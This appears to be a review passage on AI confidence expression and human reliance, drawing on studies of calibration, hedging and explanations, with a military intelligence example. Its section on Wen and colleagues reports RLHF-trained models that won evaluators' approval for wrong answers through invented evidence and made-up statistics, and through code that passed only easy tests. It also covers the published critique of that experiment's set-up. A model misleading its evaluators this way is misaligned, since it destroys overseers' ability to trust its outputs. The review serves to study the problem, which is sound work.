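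When language models give their confidence as a percentage, it has usually been too high. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, generated new yes-or-no reasoning problems that were unlikely to be in the models' training data. All five models overstated their chance of being right, by amounts ranging from 20 percentage points for OpenAI's o1 to 60 for GPT-3.5. Their stated confidence was similar, although their accuracy differed widely. People who answered a sample of the same problems expected to be right 70 percent of the time and were right 66 percent.

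The overstatement also grew as the models' stated confidence fell. For GPT-4o and o1, accuracy dropped by about 25 points for each 10-point drop in stated confidence. When stated confidence was 100 percent, it exceeded accuracy by 14 to 20 points. If accuracy fell from there at the same rate, answers given with 90 percent confidence would be right only 55 to 61 percent of the time. An operator who treated "90 percent" as almost as good as "100 percent" would overlook most of that drop in accuracy.

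#### Whether the words form a code of their own

Even if a model's phrases do not mean what people mean by them, they could be useful if the model used them consistently. An operator might learn, for instance, that one model's "perhaps" always goes with high internal confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency by instructing 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to hedge when uncertain on 11 sets of questions.

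For each sentence, the experimenters generated further answers to the same question and used another model to check how many of them contradicted it:

confidence in a sentence = 1 − (contradicting answers / all further answers)

If three out of ten further answers contradict "The compound is a depot", the sentence scores 0.7. Averaging these scores over every sentence that contains "probably" gives the confidence that the model attaches to that word. (This measures how steadily a model gives an answer, and a model can steadily give a wrong one.)

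Within one set of questions, a phrase's average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with an error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When the experimenters applied the average to a different set, the error grew to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. The averages also differed little from phrase to phrase.

Most models seemed to rank their phrases in a fairly stable order across tasks, but much of that stability came from counting "no hedge" as one of the phrases. Without it, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. An operator could perhaps learn something from whether such a model hedges at all, but not much from whether it writes "possibly" or "probably".

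#### What "very likely" goes with

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared how models and people use phrases such as "very likely". They collected values for 115 such phrases from older studies of how people interpret them, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. They then had GPT-4o answer science exam questions using such phrases, and fitted a number to each phrase so that the numbers best predicted which answers were right.

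| Phrase | Human rating | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The gap matters in intelligence work, where the ODNI's rules define "very likely" as a probability of 80 to 95 percent. A model could use the phrase for a claim whose probability is outside that range.

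The individual values deserve caution, though. They come from one older model and one set of questions, and they measure how often answers were right, not the model's internal probabilities. The fit also looks coarse, because "very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume" all received exactly the same value, and a value of zero for "likely" is hard to believe. The results are better evidence that GPT-4o does not use these phrases as people do than of how often its "very likely" answers are right. Even with the fitted values, the phrases separated GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.70.

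### How training from human preferences changes tone

Developers first train a model to predict text, then usually train it on example answers. Many go on to train it on human preferences, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Raters begin by reading two answers to the same request and choosing the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score, r. In the usual design, the difference between two scores predicts which answer a rater would choose:

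P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Most developers also add a penalty, weighted by β, that keeps the model close to its starting point.

Training can come to favour confident wording through the raters' choices. Raters may be in a hurry or unable to check a claim, which leaves them little to compare besides tone and length. The reward model learns whatever pattern their choices contain and has no separate information about which answers are true.

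The last step can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose raters compare an assured and a hedged version of the depot paragraph with the same content, and choose the assured one 55 times in 100. The reward model would learn a score difference of ln(55/45), or about 0.20. If training ran to its theoretical optimum, it would multiply the odds of the assured version by e^(0.20/β), which is about 7.4 when β is 0.1. A model that used to write each version half the time would then write the assured one 88 percent of the time. Real training only approximates this optimum, and β varies, but the example shows how training can produce overconfidence that nobody asked for.

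#### Evidence on raters' preferences

Zhou and colleagues found that raters were biased against expressions of doubt. In four public preference datasets, phrases of doubt appeared in 5.02 percent of the rejected texts and 4.47 percent of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose texts with doubt 9 percent less often than plain texts. They did not favour emphatic certainty, which was also slightly more common in rejected texts.

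A reward model trained on these collections had a much stronger preference. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, phrases of certainty 0.82 and phrases of doubt −1.86. By the formula above, a plain statement would beat a doubtful one more than 99 times in 100. Some of that gap may be an artefact of the test. The experimenters scored bare openings such as "I think it's" as replies to questions about capital cities, whereas raters had compared full texts. Still, the order of the scores fits the depot paragraph, which says the compound "is" a depot, without adding "definitely".

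The models' own wording is consistent with this. In the GPT-3 family, the version trained only to predict text and the version tuned on examples used more phrases of doubt than of certainty, while the version trained with RLHF used more phrases of certainty. LLaMA-2 also shifted towards certainty, but that comparison cannot separate the effect of RLHF from that of the earlier tuning on examples.

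Training on human approval can also make answers longer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive or verbose. It also cites a study by Singhal and others in which a model trained on upvotes from a question-and-answer site began to write longer answers of lower quality. Longer answers have room for more supporting argument, so a preference for length could also lead to more of the explanations that seem to persuade readers.

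#### Other influences on tone

Models could also pick up an assured tone before RLHF, from the example answers that developers use for tuning. Ulmer and colleagues examined four collections of such answers. In three of them, phrases of certainty outnumbered phrases of doubt, though many phrases were ambiguous.

The situation described in the prompt also affects how models express confidence. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models 250 trivia questions in several invented settings. In a neutral setting, most models expressed their confidence either in words or in numbers, or not at all. When the prompt cast the model as a citizen addressing a monarch, the models almost always expressed it, often in both forms. The match between expressed confidence and accuracy also changed drastically between settings, although the questions were identical. The study did not include a military setting,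 but a prompt that casts the model as a staff officer writing for a general might change how doubtful an assessment sounds even if the evidence is the same.

Tuning can also make a model's stated confidence more accurate. In Terranova and colleagues' comparison, tuned models had worse-calibrated internal probabilities than the untuned versions, but the confidence they expressed in words and percentages was better calibrated. The tuned models' internal probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better.

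### An experiment in which training raised approval of wrong answers

If raters miss errors, a model can raise its score by making wrong answers look right. Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF has this effect. In one task, a Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could consult the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a coding model wrote short programs, and ten students had ten minutes to check each one and could run their own tests. For 250 questions per task, the evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

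For the passage questions, the experimenters tried two reward models, one trained on ratings of similar arguments and one on users' general preferences between chatbots. For the programming tasks, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, to imitate evaluators who check only simple cases.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval of all outputs (points) | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
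|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. The evaluators did not put in less effort after training. They used the full three minutes on the passages in both cases and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model. Before training, an argument might support one answer at the start and the other at the end. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and evaluators found the invented evidence in them more convincing. One argument included made-up statistics that an evaluator gave as the reason for agreeing.

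This does not isolate the effect of polished wording, because consistency and evidence changed along with style. After training, evaluators approved wrong programs more often, even though the programs had more tangled logic and were harder to read. Evaluators had to rely on their tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

#### The dispute over the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found problems that the original paper had not mentioned. The training program cut the passages so short that, by their estimate, 86 to 88 percent of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text, so the language model could not learn to answer correctly. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument but not the passage, so it could not score answers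 by whether they were correct.

They corrected both problems in the version with general chatbot preferences, used a newer Llama model, and let it reason before answering. RLHF then raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. When they put the cuts back but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the study with human evaluators. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but think the reported effects are probably much too large.

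*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes the original team's reply. The team argues that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that they withheld the passage on purpose because real raters don't have time to check long documents. They still maintain that the misleading behaviour was unintended.

The evaluators' judgments are still valid evidence that people under time pressure approve more wrong answers when the arguments become more persuasive. The experiment is much weaker evidence that well-run RLHF produces such arguments. The critique also helps show that the danger is greatest when the grader cannot see the source. An armed force could recreate that condition by tuning a model on ratings from officers who were given the finished assessments but not the imagery scores and database dates.

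### What readers do with the phrases

Counts of hedges and error rates don't measure how readers behave, so Zhou and colleagues also tested people. They showed 25 participants hard questions about capital cities, each with only the opening of a model's answer, such as "I'm certain it's". Participants then chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer later. They relied on the model almost 90 percent of the time when the opening expressed certainty, and just as often when it was a plain statement. When it expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90 percent of the time. This suggests that people could rely on a model that never hedges as much as on one that expresses certainty.

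In a longer game, new groups of 25 saw full answers and learned after each of 50 questions whether they had chosen correctly. When all correct answers were worded confidently and all wrong ones hesitantly, participants chose correctly 97 percent of the time. Another group saw five confident wrong answers among the first 20 questions. They chose correctly in 76 percent of those early rounds and only 86 percent of the later ones, although the wording had become reliable by then. A group that saw five hesitant correct answers recovered fully, to 98 percent. The experimenters removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants as likely spammers, so these scores are probably higher than the average reader would achieve.

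Sun and colleagues let people revise their own answers after seeing a model's. The participants' accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, but their confidence rose by more. Their overconfidence grew by 4.2 points when they saw only the model's answer, and by 7.6 points when they also saw its stated confidence. Seeing the stated confidence did not significantly improve their accuracy further.

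Participants in the capital-city test saw no answer and had no records to check, so the 90 percent figures measure how people interpret a phrase but do not predict what an operator would do.

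## Experiments that vary how certain the model sounds

An operator who doubts an assessment can usually look at something else before deciding. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But*, tested hedges under conditions closer to that. They showed people complete answers with links to sources, and let them search the internet. (Three of the researchers, including Kim, also worked on the later study of explanations, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*.)

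### Hedges on medical answers

The participants, 404 crowd workers in the United States, each answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. One group of 114 worked without AI. The rest saw answers that the experimenters had obtained from Microsoft's Copilot search assistant in July 2023. Four of the eight Copilot answers were wrong.

A control group of 104 people saw the answers without hedges. For the other two groups, the experimenters replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" with a hedge in half of the answers and left the rest of the text unchanged. One group, of 92 people, saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other, of 94, saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

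| | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, general hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Final answer was correct | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

Access to unhedged answers, half of which were wrong, lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points. First-person hedges recovered most of the loss. Compared with the control group, they significantly lowered agreement and raised accuracy. General hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but not significantly. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so these results do not show that first-person hedges work better. The two groups did differ in how willing people were to use the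 system afterwards.

In an unplanned analysis, the experimenters looked separately at the questions the AI got wrong. People in the control group accepted 67 percent of the wrong answers. People without AI gave the same wrong answers 35 percent of the time, so roughly half of the control group's errors would probably have happened anyway. People who saw first-person hedges still accepted 48 percent of the wrong answers, and those who saw general hedges accepted 52 percent.

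People who saw first-person hedges on some answers were also less likely to accept wrong answers that had no hedge. They accepted these 56 percent of the time, 11 points less than the control group. Perhaps seeing "I'm not sure" on some answers made them warier of the others, or perhaps the group happened to contain more careful people. Neither hedged group accepted noticeably more of the unhedged wrong answers than the control group did, which is some reassurance that hedging some answers doesn't make the rest look safe. One participant did say, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct", but the group results don't show that pattern.

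Hedges also prompted some checking. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34 percent of the hedged answers and 23 percent of the unhedged ones. Among people who had no AI, the figure was 93 percent. Whether people had an AI answer seems to have affected searching much more than how that answer was worded.

After the task, participants in the hedged groups explained why they thought the system had expressed doubt. Those who saw first-person hedges were more likely to blame the system's limitations (21 percent, against 7 percent). Those who saw general hedges more often mentioned conflicting information or a hard question. This resembles the earlier finding about human advisers, who lost standing by saying they were "not sure" but not by giving a probability. Designers may therefore face a trade-off, because the wording that most clearly reduced overreliance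 in this experiment also made people less willing to use the system.

The results come from a single session, and the experimenters excluded 38 percent of the responses under rules they had set beforehand. The yes-or-no format may also matter. In another experiment, which used questions with four options, hedging did not improve people's accuracy and may have lowered it. An operator who doubts the model's "yes" on whether a compound is a depot has only "no" left, but a commander who doubts its choice among four plans still has to find the right one among the other three.

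### Why a hedge has to track error

Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones. The hedges could help only by making people more cautious or getting them to check the answers.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% |
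| General group, no hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| General group, hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% |

In every comparison, people accepted both right and wrong answers less often. Rough signal detection estimates from group averages make the pattern clearer. With first-person hedges, d′, which measures the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, hardly changed (from 1.26 to 1.29), while the bias toward accepting answers, measured by c, weakened (from −0.79 to −0.59). With general hedges, d′ fell from 1.18 to 0.91. Within each group, the hedge mostly made people less willing to accept answers, without making them better at spotting wrong ones.

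Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the system is wrong. In the experiment it was wrong half the time, so extra caution helped. If people responded to hedges in the same way when 80 answers in 100 were right, a first-person hedge would slightly lower correct decisions, from 82.5 to 81.8 in 100, and a general hedge would lower them from 82.4 to 76.1. The first-person hedge would still reduce total harm if accepting a wrong assessment were more than about 1.4 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. For the general hedge to do so, it would have to be more than about 3.1 times as harmful.

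Hedging mainly on wrong answers can work better than this. In an invented example, an operator accepts 90 percent of unhedged assessments and 50 percent of hedged ones, whether or not they are right. The operator receives 100 assessments, 80 of them right.

| Where the hedges go | Right ones accepted (of 80) | Wrong ones accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 72 | 18 | 74 |
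| On every assessment | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| On 24 chosen at random | 64 | 16 | 68 |
| On 16 wrong ones and 8 right ones | 69 | 12 | 77 |

Hedging every assessment almost halves the number of wrong assessments the operator accepts, but it also almost halves the number of correct ones, and the operator's decisions end up no better than chance. Real readers would probably stop noticing a phrase that opens every assessment, and then it would have no effect. The last two rows contain the same number of hedges, but moving them onto the wrong assessments gives the operator nine more correct decisions, with no change in how the operator reads the assessments.

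Some experiments support this. In the game run by Zhou and colleagues, people did very well when confident wording always accompanied right answers. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment by Radensky and others on a chatbot that recommended music, in which accurate signals of confidence raised trust the most without encouraging overreliance. But the evidence is thin. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues point out in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* that few researchers have compared well-calibrated confidence scores with badly calibrated ones. The measurements of real models described earlier also suggest that their hedges are only loosely related to their errors, so a staff that instructs a model to "express uncertainty" might get results closer to the table's random row than to its last row.

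### How much doubt, and doubt about what

Xu, Song and Lee (2025), cited in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, compared levels of uncertainty, whereas the experiments above only varied whether a hedge was present. Their 156 participants played Codenames, a word-guessing game, with help from a language model. Medium uncertainty led to more trust, more satisfaction and better performance than high or low uncertainty, whether or not the model's advice was accurate.

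If a moderate hedge also raises trust in bad advice, it works partly as a persuasive device, which is a concern. Kim and colleagues cite marketing research by Oba and Berger in which "probably" persuaded people more than "possibly", and they warn that someone could deliberately add hedges to a model's output to make it more convincing. An operator might read "The compound is probably a depot" as the work of a careful analyst and believe it more readily than a flat assertion. The Codenames result cannot establish whether this happens with operators. Guesses in a word game are obviously uncertain, so total confidence may seem odd to a player but not to a reader of an intelligence summary. Higher trust also doesn't necessarily lead to more reliance.

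Why a model is uncertain may affect people's reliance on it as much as how uncertain it is. In an experiment with 240 people on predicting health insurance costs, some were told that an AI prediction was uncertain because the data were inherently random, and others that it was uncertain because of gaps in what the system had learned. Both explanations lowered reliance, but the one citing randomness lowered it more. This fits poorly with the medical experiment, where the hedges that people more often blamed on the system had, if anything, the larger effect. The tasks are too different to support a firm conclusion. People who hear that insurance costs are random may decide that no adviser could predict them well, whereas a medical question has an answer that somebody could look up.

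A Chinese experiment, *人机互动中不确定性表达的双重效应* (2025) ("Dual Effects of Uncertainty Expression in Human-Computer Interaction"), had 547 participants talk with a language model about a disputed scientific topic. Highly uncertain statements lowered their trust in both the information and its source, and made the technology under discussion seem riskier. Yet the same participants had longer conversations with more turns, which the experimenters took as a sign of wanting to know more. For some participants, the model also played a journalist, a scientist or an ordinary internet user, but the role made no significant difference to trust.

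When a hedge prompts an operator to ask the same model another question, the answer is not an independent check. If the model never received the sensor score of 0.54, the operator cannot learn it by asking more questions about the compound.

#### Hedges in other languages

Readers respond to hedges differently in different languages. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* tested this with 45 speakers each of French, German and Japanese, all of whom also spoke English. Each person did a version of Zhou and colleagues' capital-city test, with 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, and again saw only the opening of each answer. Because the test compared the same people in two languages, the differences between languages can't be explained by, say, the Japanese speakers being more trusting in general.

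People relied on strongly worded openings 66 percent of the time in English, 55 percent in French, 62 percent in German and 79 percent in Japanese. The English figure is well below the almost 90 percent that Zhou and colleagues found with the same kind of task, so none of these rates should be treated as fixed. For weak and moderate hedges, reliance in French and German did not differ significantly from reliance in English. In Japanese, people relied more on every kind of hedged or emphatic opening than they did in English.

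The likely explanation is that Japanese speakers hedge routinely. Readers who are used to seeing "I think" before things the writer knows well will not take it as much of a warning. GPT-4o also hedged often in Japanese, where 59 percent of its phrases of confidence or doubt were weak.

The experimenters multiplied how often people relied on strong wording by how often strongly worded answers were wrong. For GPT-4o, this gives 7.5 percent in English, 8.7 in French, 9.6 in German and 11.7 in Japanese. They conclude that Japanese readers run about one and a half times the risk that English readers do. But the figure covers only strongly worded answers and doesn't reflect how common those are. A model that almost never sounded certain in Japanese would expose its readers to few confident errors, even if they believed all of them. The experiment does establish that a hedge can lose force in translation,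 which could matter when allied staffs share an assessment in more than one language.

Hedges can also weaken when one model passes text to another. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read a hedged text and an assertive text about artificial sweeteners, either in the original or after AI systems had passed them along. They rated the passed-along versions of both texts as more credible, trustworthy and convincing. For the hedged text, their rating of how appropriate its level of confidence was rose from 3.72 to 4.74. The researchers describe the process as smoothing, in which hedged language becomes more assertive. People's intentions to act on the texts did not change to match, so this is evidence about impressions more than about reliance. Still, it suggests that a careful hedge in the first summary may not be enough if other models go on to summarise that summary.

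### Certainty that readers supply themselves

Readers usually know whether a person or a machine wrote a text, and their expectations of each could affect how certain the text seems.

Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, tested how people judge confidence when they have no wording to go on. In the first of seven experiments, 113 people watched another participant and a robot pick which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. After each choice, they rated how confident the other participant or the robot seemed, from 0 to 100. Although the same statistical model generated both sets of choices and response times, people gave the robot an average rating of 54 and the human 46.

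The gap also appeared when the experimenters dropped the picture of the robot and called it a "computer algorithm" (57 against 48). It was smaller for a general-knowledge task, judging which of two countries had more people (63 against 59). There was no overall difference when the task was to name the emotion on a face.

That pattern suggests that people were drawing on their beliefs about what machines are good at. The last experiment tested this directly. Participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79 percent of the time and the other 54 percent. The experimenters then made the two equally accurate, but people still judged the one that had started out better to be more confident, by about 4 points.

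In one experiment, 52 people made a choice, saw advice that sometimes contradicted it, and could then change their minds. The odds that they switched were about four times as high when the advice came from an algorithm as when it came from another person, although both sources were equally accurate.

None of this involved a language model or any text, so it does not show that people would read the same sentence as more certain when a machine wrote it, but it makes that plausible. Removing every "confirms" and "definitely" from an assessment therefore might not make it seem tentative. An operator who believes that software is better than people at spotting trucks may read a sentence as confident even when its wording is not. The effect was strongest at the start of a block of trials and shrank as people watched more choices, so experience with a system might reduce it.

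People also thought that faster choices were more confident, and in the first experiment this link was stronger for the robot than for the human. A person's quick answer often does mean that the question was easy, but a language model may answer a hard question just as quickly, so the same inference could mislead an operator.

### Scores, diagrams and highlighted words

A designer can leave a model's answer as written and show the uncertainty beside or on top of it, for example by highlighting the doubtful parts. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments that tested such highlighting, one by Spatharioti and others on a model's answers in a search tool and one by Vasconcelos and others on suggested computer code. Kim and colleagues consider both encouraging, particularly when the uncertainty estimates are well calibrated.

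*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), a later experiment, had less encouraging results. It compared three displays with a plain answer, using 192 people in four equal groups. The task closely followed the earlier medical one, with eight hard questions and four wrong answers. All groups saw answers with the same content, written by GPT-4o-mini.

One group saw a single bar showing how uncertain the model was about the whole answer. Another saw the answer as a diagram, with a central claim connected to the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The last group saw each word on a red background, which was darker for words the model had given a lower probability.

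| | Plain answer | Single score | Diagram of claims | Marked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

A display that marked individual words was meant to encourage caution, but it made people agree with the AI more often. Agreement rose about as much when the AI was right (from 83 to 89 percent) as when it was wrong (from 52 to 57 percent). None of the displays improved accuracy.

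It is unclear why a warning would have this effect. One possible explanation is that word probabilities depend partly on phrasing, so the marks may not fall where the facts are doubtful. In the depot paragraph, a system might shade "typical", because several other words would fit, and leave "confirms" unmarked. A reader could then assume the unshaded words had been verified. Some participants found the marks helpful for deciding what to check, while others disliked them.

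The diagram did not change agreement, but it reduced outside checking. People who saw it clicked on a link for 32 percent of the questions and searched the web for 25 percent, compared with 56 and 34 percent for those who saw plain answers. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool already seemed to summarise "all key information". A diagram with arguments on both sides may feel like the result of a check, even though every argument in it comes from the model being checked.

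The diagram may have helped people decide when to search. Those who saw it searched on 34 percent of questions when the AI was wrong and 16 percent when it was right, whereas people with plain answers showed no significant difference. Any benefit was too small to show up in their accuracy, which was almost the same as with plain answers.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of the level of detail from the effects of other differences between the displays. The shading came from word probabilities, the other scores came from the model's own statements, and the diagram also reorganised the answer. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this by arguing that each level of detail needs its own method in practice. They also chose not to select answers with good uncertainty scores, so the displayed scores tended to be overconfident, as such scores usually are. Better scores might have produced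 better results.

### A null result for language-model advice

An experiment from January 2024 found no sign that people trust a language model more than other sources of AI advice, although one might expect them to if assured wording leads to overreliance. In the experiment, 199 people in the United States answered three obscure questions, such as who wrote the *Codex Seraphinianus*, an illustrated encyclopedia of an imaginary world. An "AI-assistant" recommended answers. For half of the participants, ChatGPT had written the recommendations. The others saw passages that Google's search engine had automatically picked out of websites. Some recommendations were wrong. The experimenters created the wrong Google passages by inserting the false details from ChatGPT's answers.

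Participants gained five cents for a correct answer, lost five for an incorrect one, and could decline to answer. How often they relied on ChatGPT and on Google did not differ significantly for any of the three questions. Their trust ratings were also close, at 5.04 out of 7 for ChatGPT and 4.99 for Google after the first question. The published analysis reports that trust in ChatGPT fell faster between the first and second questions, but the test statistic it gives (F = 1.01) is far too small for the stated significance level, so that finding is best disregarded.

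This does not contradict the experiments on hedging, because both recommendations were fluent and confident. The Google passage with the false author states that the book was "created by Italian artist, architect and industrial designer Aldo Cataldi", which is at least as confident as ChatGPT's version, where Cataldi is "widely believed" to be the author. To measure the effect of fluent, confident wording, the experiment would have needed a hesitant or clumsy version of each text.

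It also does not contradict the work on robots and algorithms, because people in those studies knew whether they were watching a human or a machine. Here, everyone believed the advice came from an AI assistant but did not know which kind.

The null result is only weak evidence against the stronger claim that text written by a language model influences readers more than ordinary confident prose does. With about 100 people per group and one decision per question, the experiment could reliably have detected only a difference in reliance of at least roughly 15 to 20 percentage points. It could have missed an effect as small as the one in the medical experiment, where first-person hedges lowered agreement by 6 points.

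## Experiments that vary explanations and their length

The depot paragraph sounds certain and also gives reasons for its answer. An operator might check those reasons and find a weak one, or might be reassured that reasons were given and read on without checking them. To find out which is more common, experimenters have shown some people a model's answer alone and others the same answer with supporting details.

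### What readers can tell from an ordinary explanation

Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people can judge an answer when they have little information besides the explanation. Their two main experiments had 301 participants. In the first, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and its default explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. All three models are now old. The researchers picked questions from across the range of the models' internal confidence, which made some of the sets harder than usual. The small GPT-4o model was right on 63 percent of its questions, compared with 85 percent in a larger sample.

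| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (AUC): model's internal confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Discrimination: readers, default explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Discrimination: readers, wording matched to internal confidence | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Calibration error: model's internal confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Calibration error: readers, default explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
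| Calibration error: readers, wording matched to internal confidence | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

Readers who saw default explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities contained a fair amount of information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it. On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly erred by overestimating the models' accuracy.

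There was no evidence that people who thought they knew a topic did better. For GPT-3.5's answers, the AUC was 0.600 for those who rated their own knowledge above 50 percent and 0.579 for the rest. The participants were members of the public rating themselves on school and university subjects, so the result does not show that real expertise doesn't help.

Steyvers and colleagues conjecture that default explanations hide doubt because a model writes each word to fit the words before it. Once it has written "The compound is an active military depot", the most fitting continuation is a set of reasons why that is true, even if the model gave "depot" a probability of only 0.55. They compare this to the way people like an option more after choosing it.

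### Longer explanations and greater confidence

In the second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that the models had been instructed to write with one of three levels of certainty ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and at one of three lengths. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had a median of 24 to 34. The shortest version had about nine words and gave no reasons, as in "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

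Readers were more confident in the answer when the explanation was longer. The evidence for this was strong, with a Bayes factor of 25 for long explanations over short ones and more than 100 for short ones over a bare nine-word statement with no reasoning. (A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit a real difference with how well they fit no difference.) But the long explanations, which ran to as many as a hundred words, did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers' AUC, which measures this ability, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 favours no difference between the two.

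Both figures are a little below the 0.59 from the first experiment, probably because the experimenters assigned the levels of certainty without regard to the models' confidence, so answers with "I am sure" were no more likely to be right.

Steyvers and colleagues think that readers were processing the text shallowly and using length as a cue. That is plausible, but longer explanations also contain more reasons, and the experiment did not separate the effect of length from the effect of reasons. Someone who reads four arguments for an answer and can't fault any of them has some reason to feel surer than someone who reads one. An experiment that isolated length would need to pad a text without adding to its argument. The distinction may not matter much to an operator, since models add words and reasons together. The depot paragraph, at 33 words, is about as long as the short explanations in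 this experiment, and its first sentence alone would resemble the bare statement.

#### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues used the same data to test a remedy. They kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, for example "not sure" where that confidence was low. In these ratings, readers' AUC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69, and their calibration error fell for all three models.

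The size of that gain is uncertain because the experimenters chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results on the same ratings they then scored. For GPT-3.5, averaging over all possible cut-offs gives an AUC of 0.65 instead of 0.69, so a little over half of the improvement remains. A further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their default explanations in a more or less confident tone, produced similar results. No participant in these experiments used a system that matched its wording to its confidence throughout, so none could learn from experience that its hedges signalled lower confidence.

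Better estimates did not lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also answered each question themselves after reading the explanation, and they chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions. Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence did not change this. These readers mostly lacked the knowledge to find the right answer once they doubted the model's. An operator who doubts an assessment can take other steps, such as waiting or asking for new imagery, so knowing better which assessments are doubtful could help an operator more than it helped these participants.

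### Explanations for right and wrong answers

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the early experiments that measured people's decisions rather than their ratings of confidence. Eighty people, in five groups of 16, each judged whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be deceptive, and half were false. One group saw only the claims, and another also saw ten passages from Wikipedia. A third group saw a paragraph with GPT-3.5's verdict on the claim and an explanation, and a fourth saw both the paragraph and the passages. The last group saw a paragraph with an argument that the claim was true beside another with an argument that it was false. GPT-3.5's verdicts were right 78 percent of the time.

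| Judged correctly when GPT-3.5's verdict was | Claim only | Passages | Explanation | Explanation and passages | Arguments on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 61% | 79% | 87% | 87% | 73% |
| Wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% | 43% | 56% |

Overall, people with explanations did about as well as people with passages (74 and 73 percent), and they needed 1.0 minute per claim instead of 2.5. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people who had no help. They also spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, which suggests that they did not notice anything odd about the wrong ones.

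This does not show that the explanation itself misled people, because those who saw no explanation also saw no verdict. A verdict alone, such as "The claim is false", might have misled people just as often.

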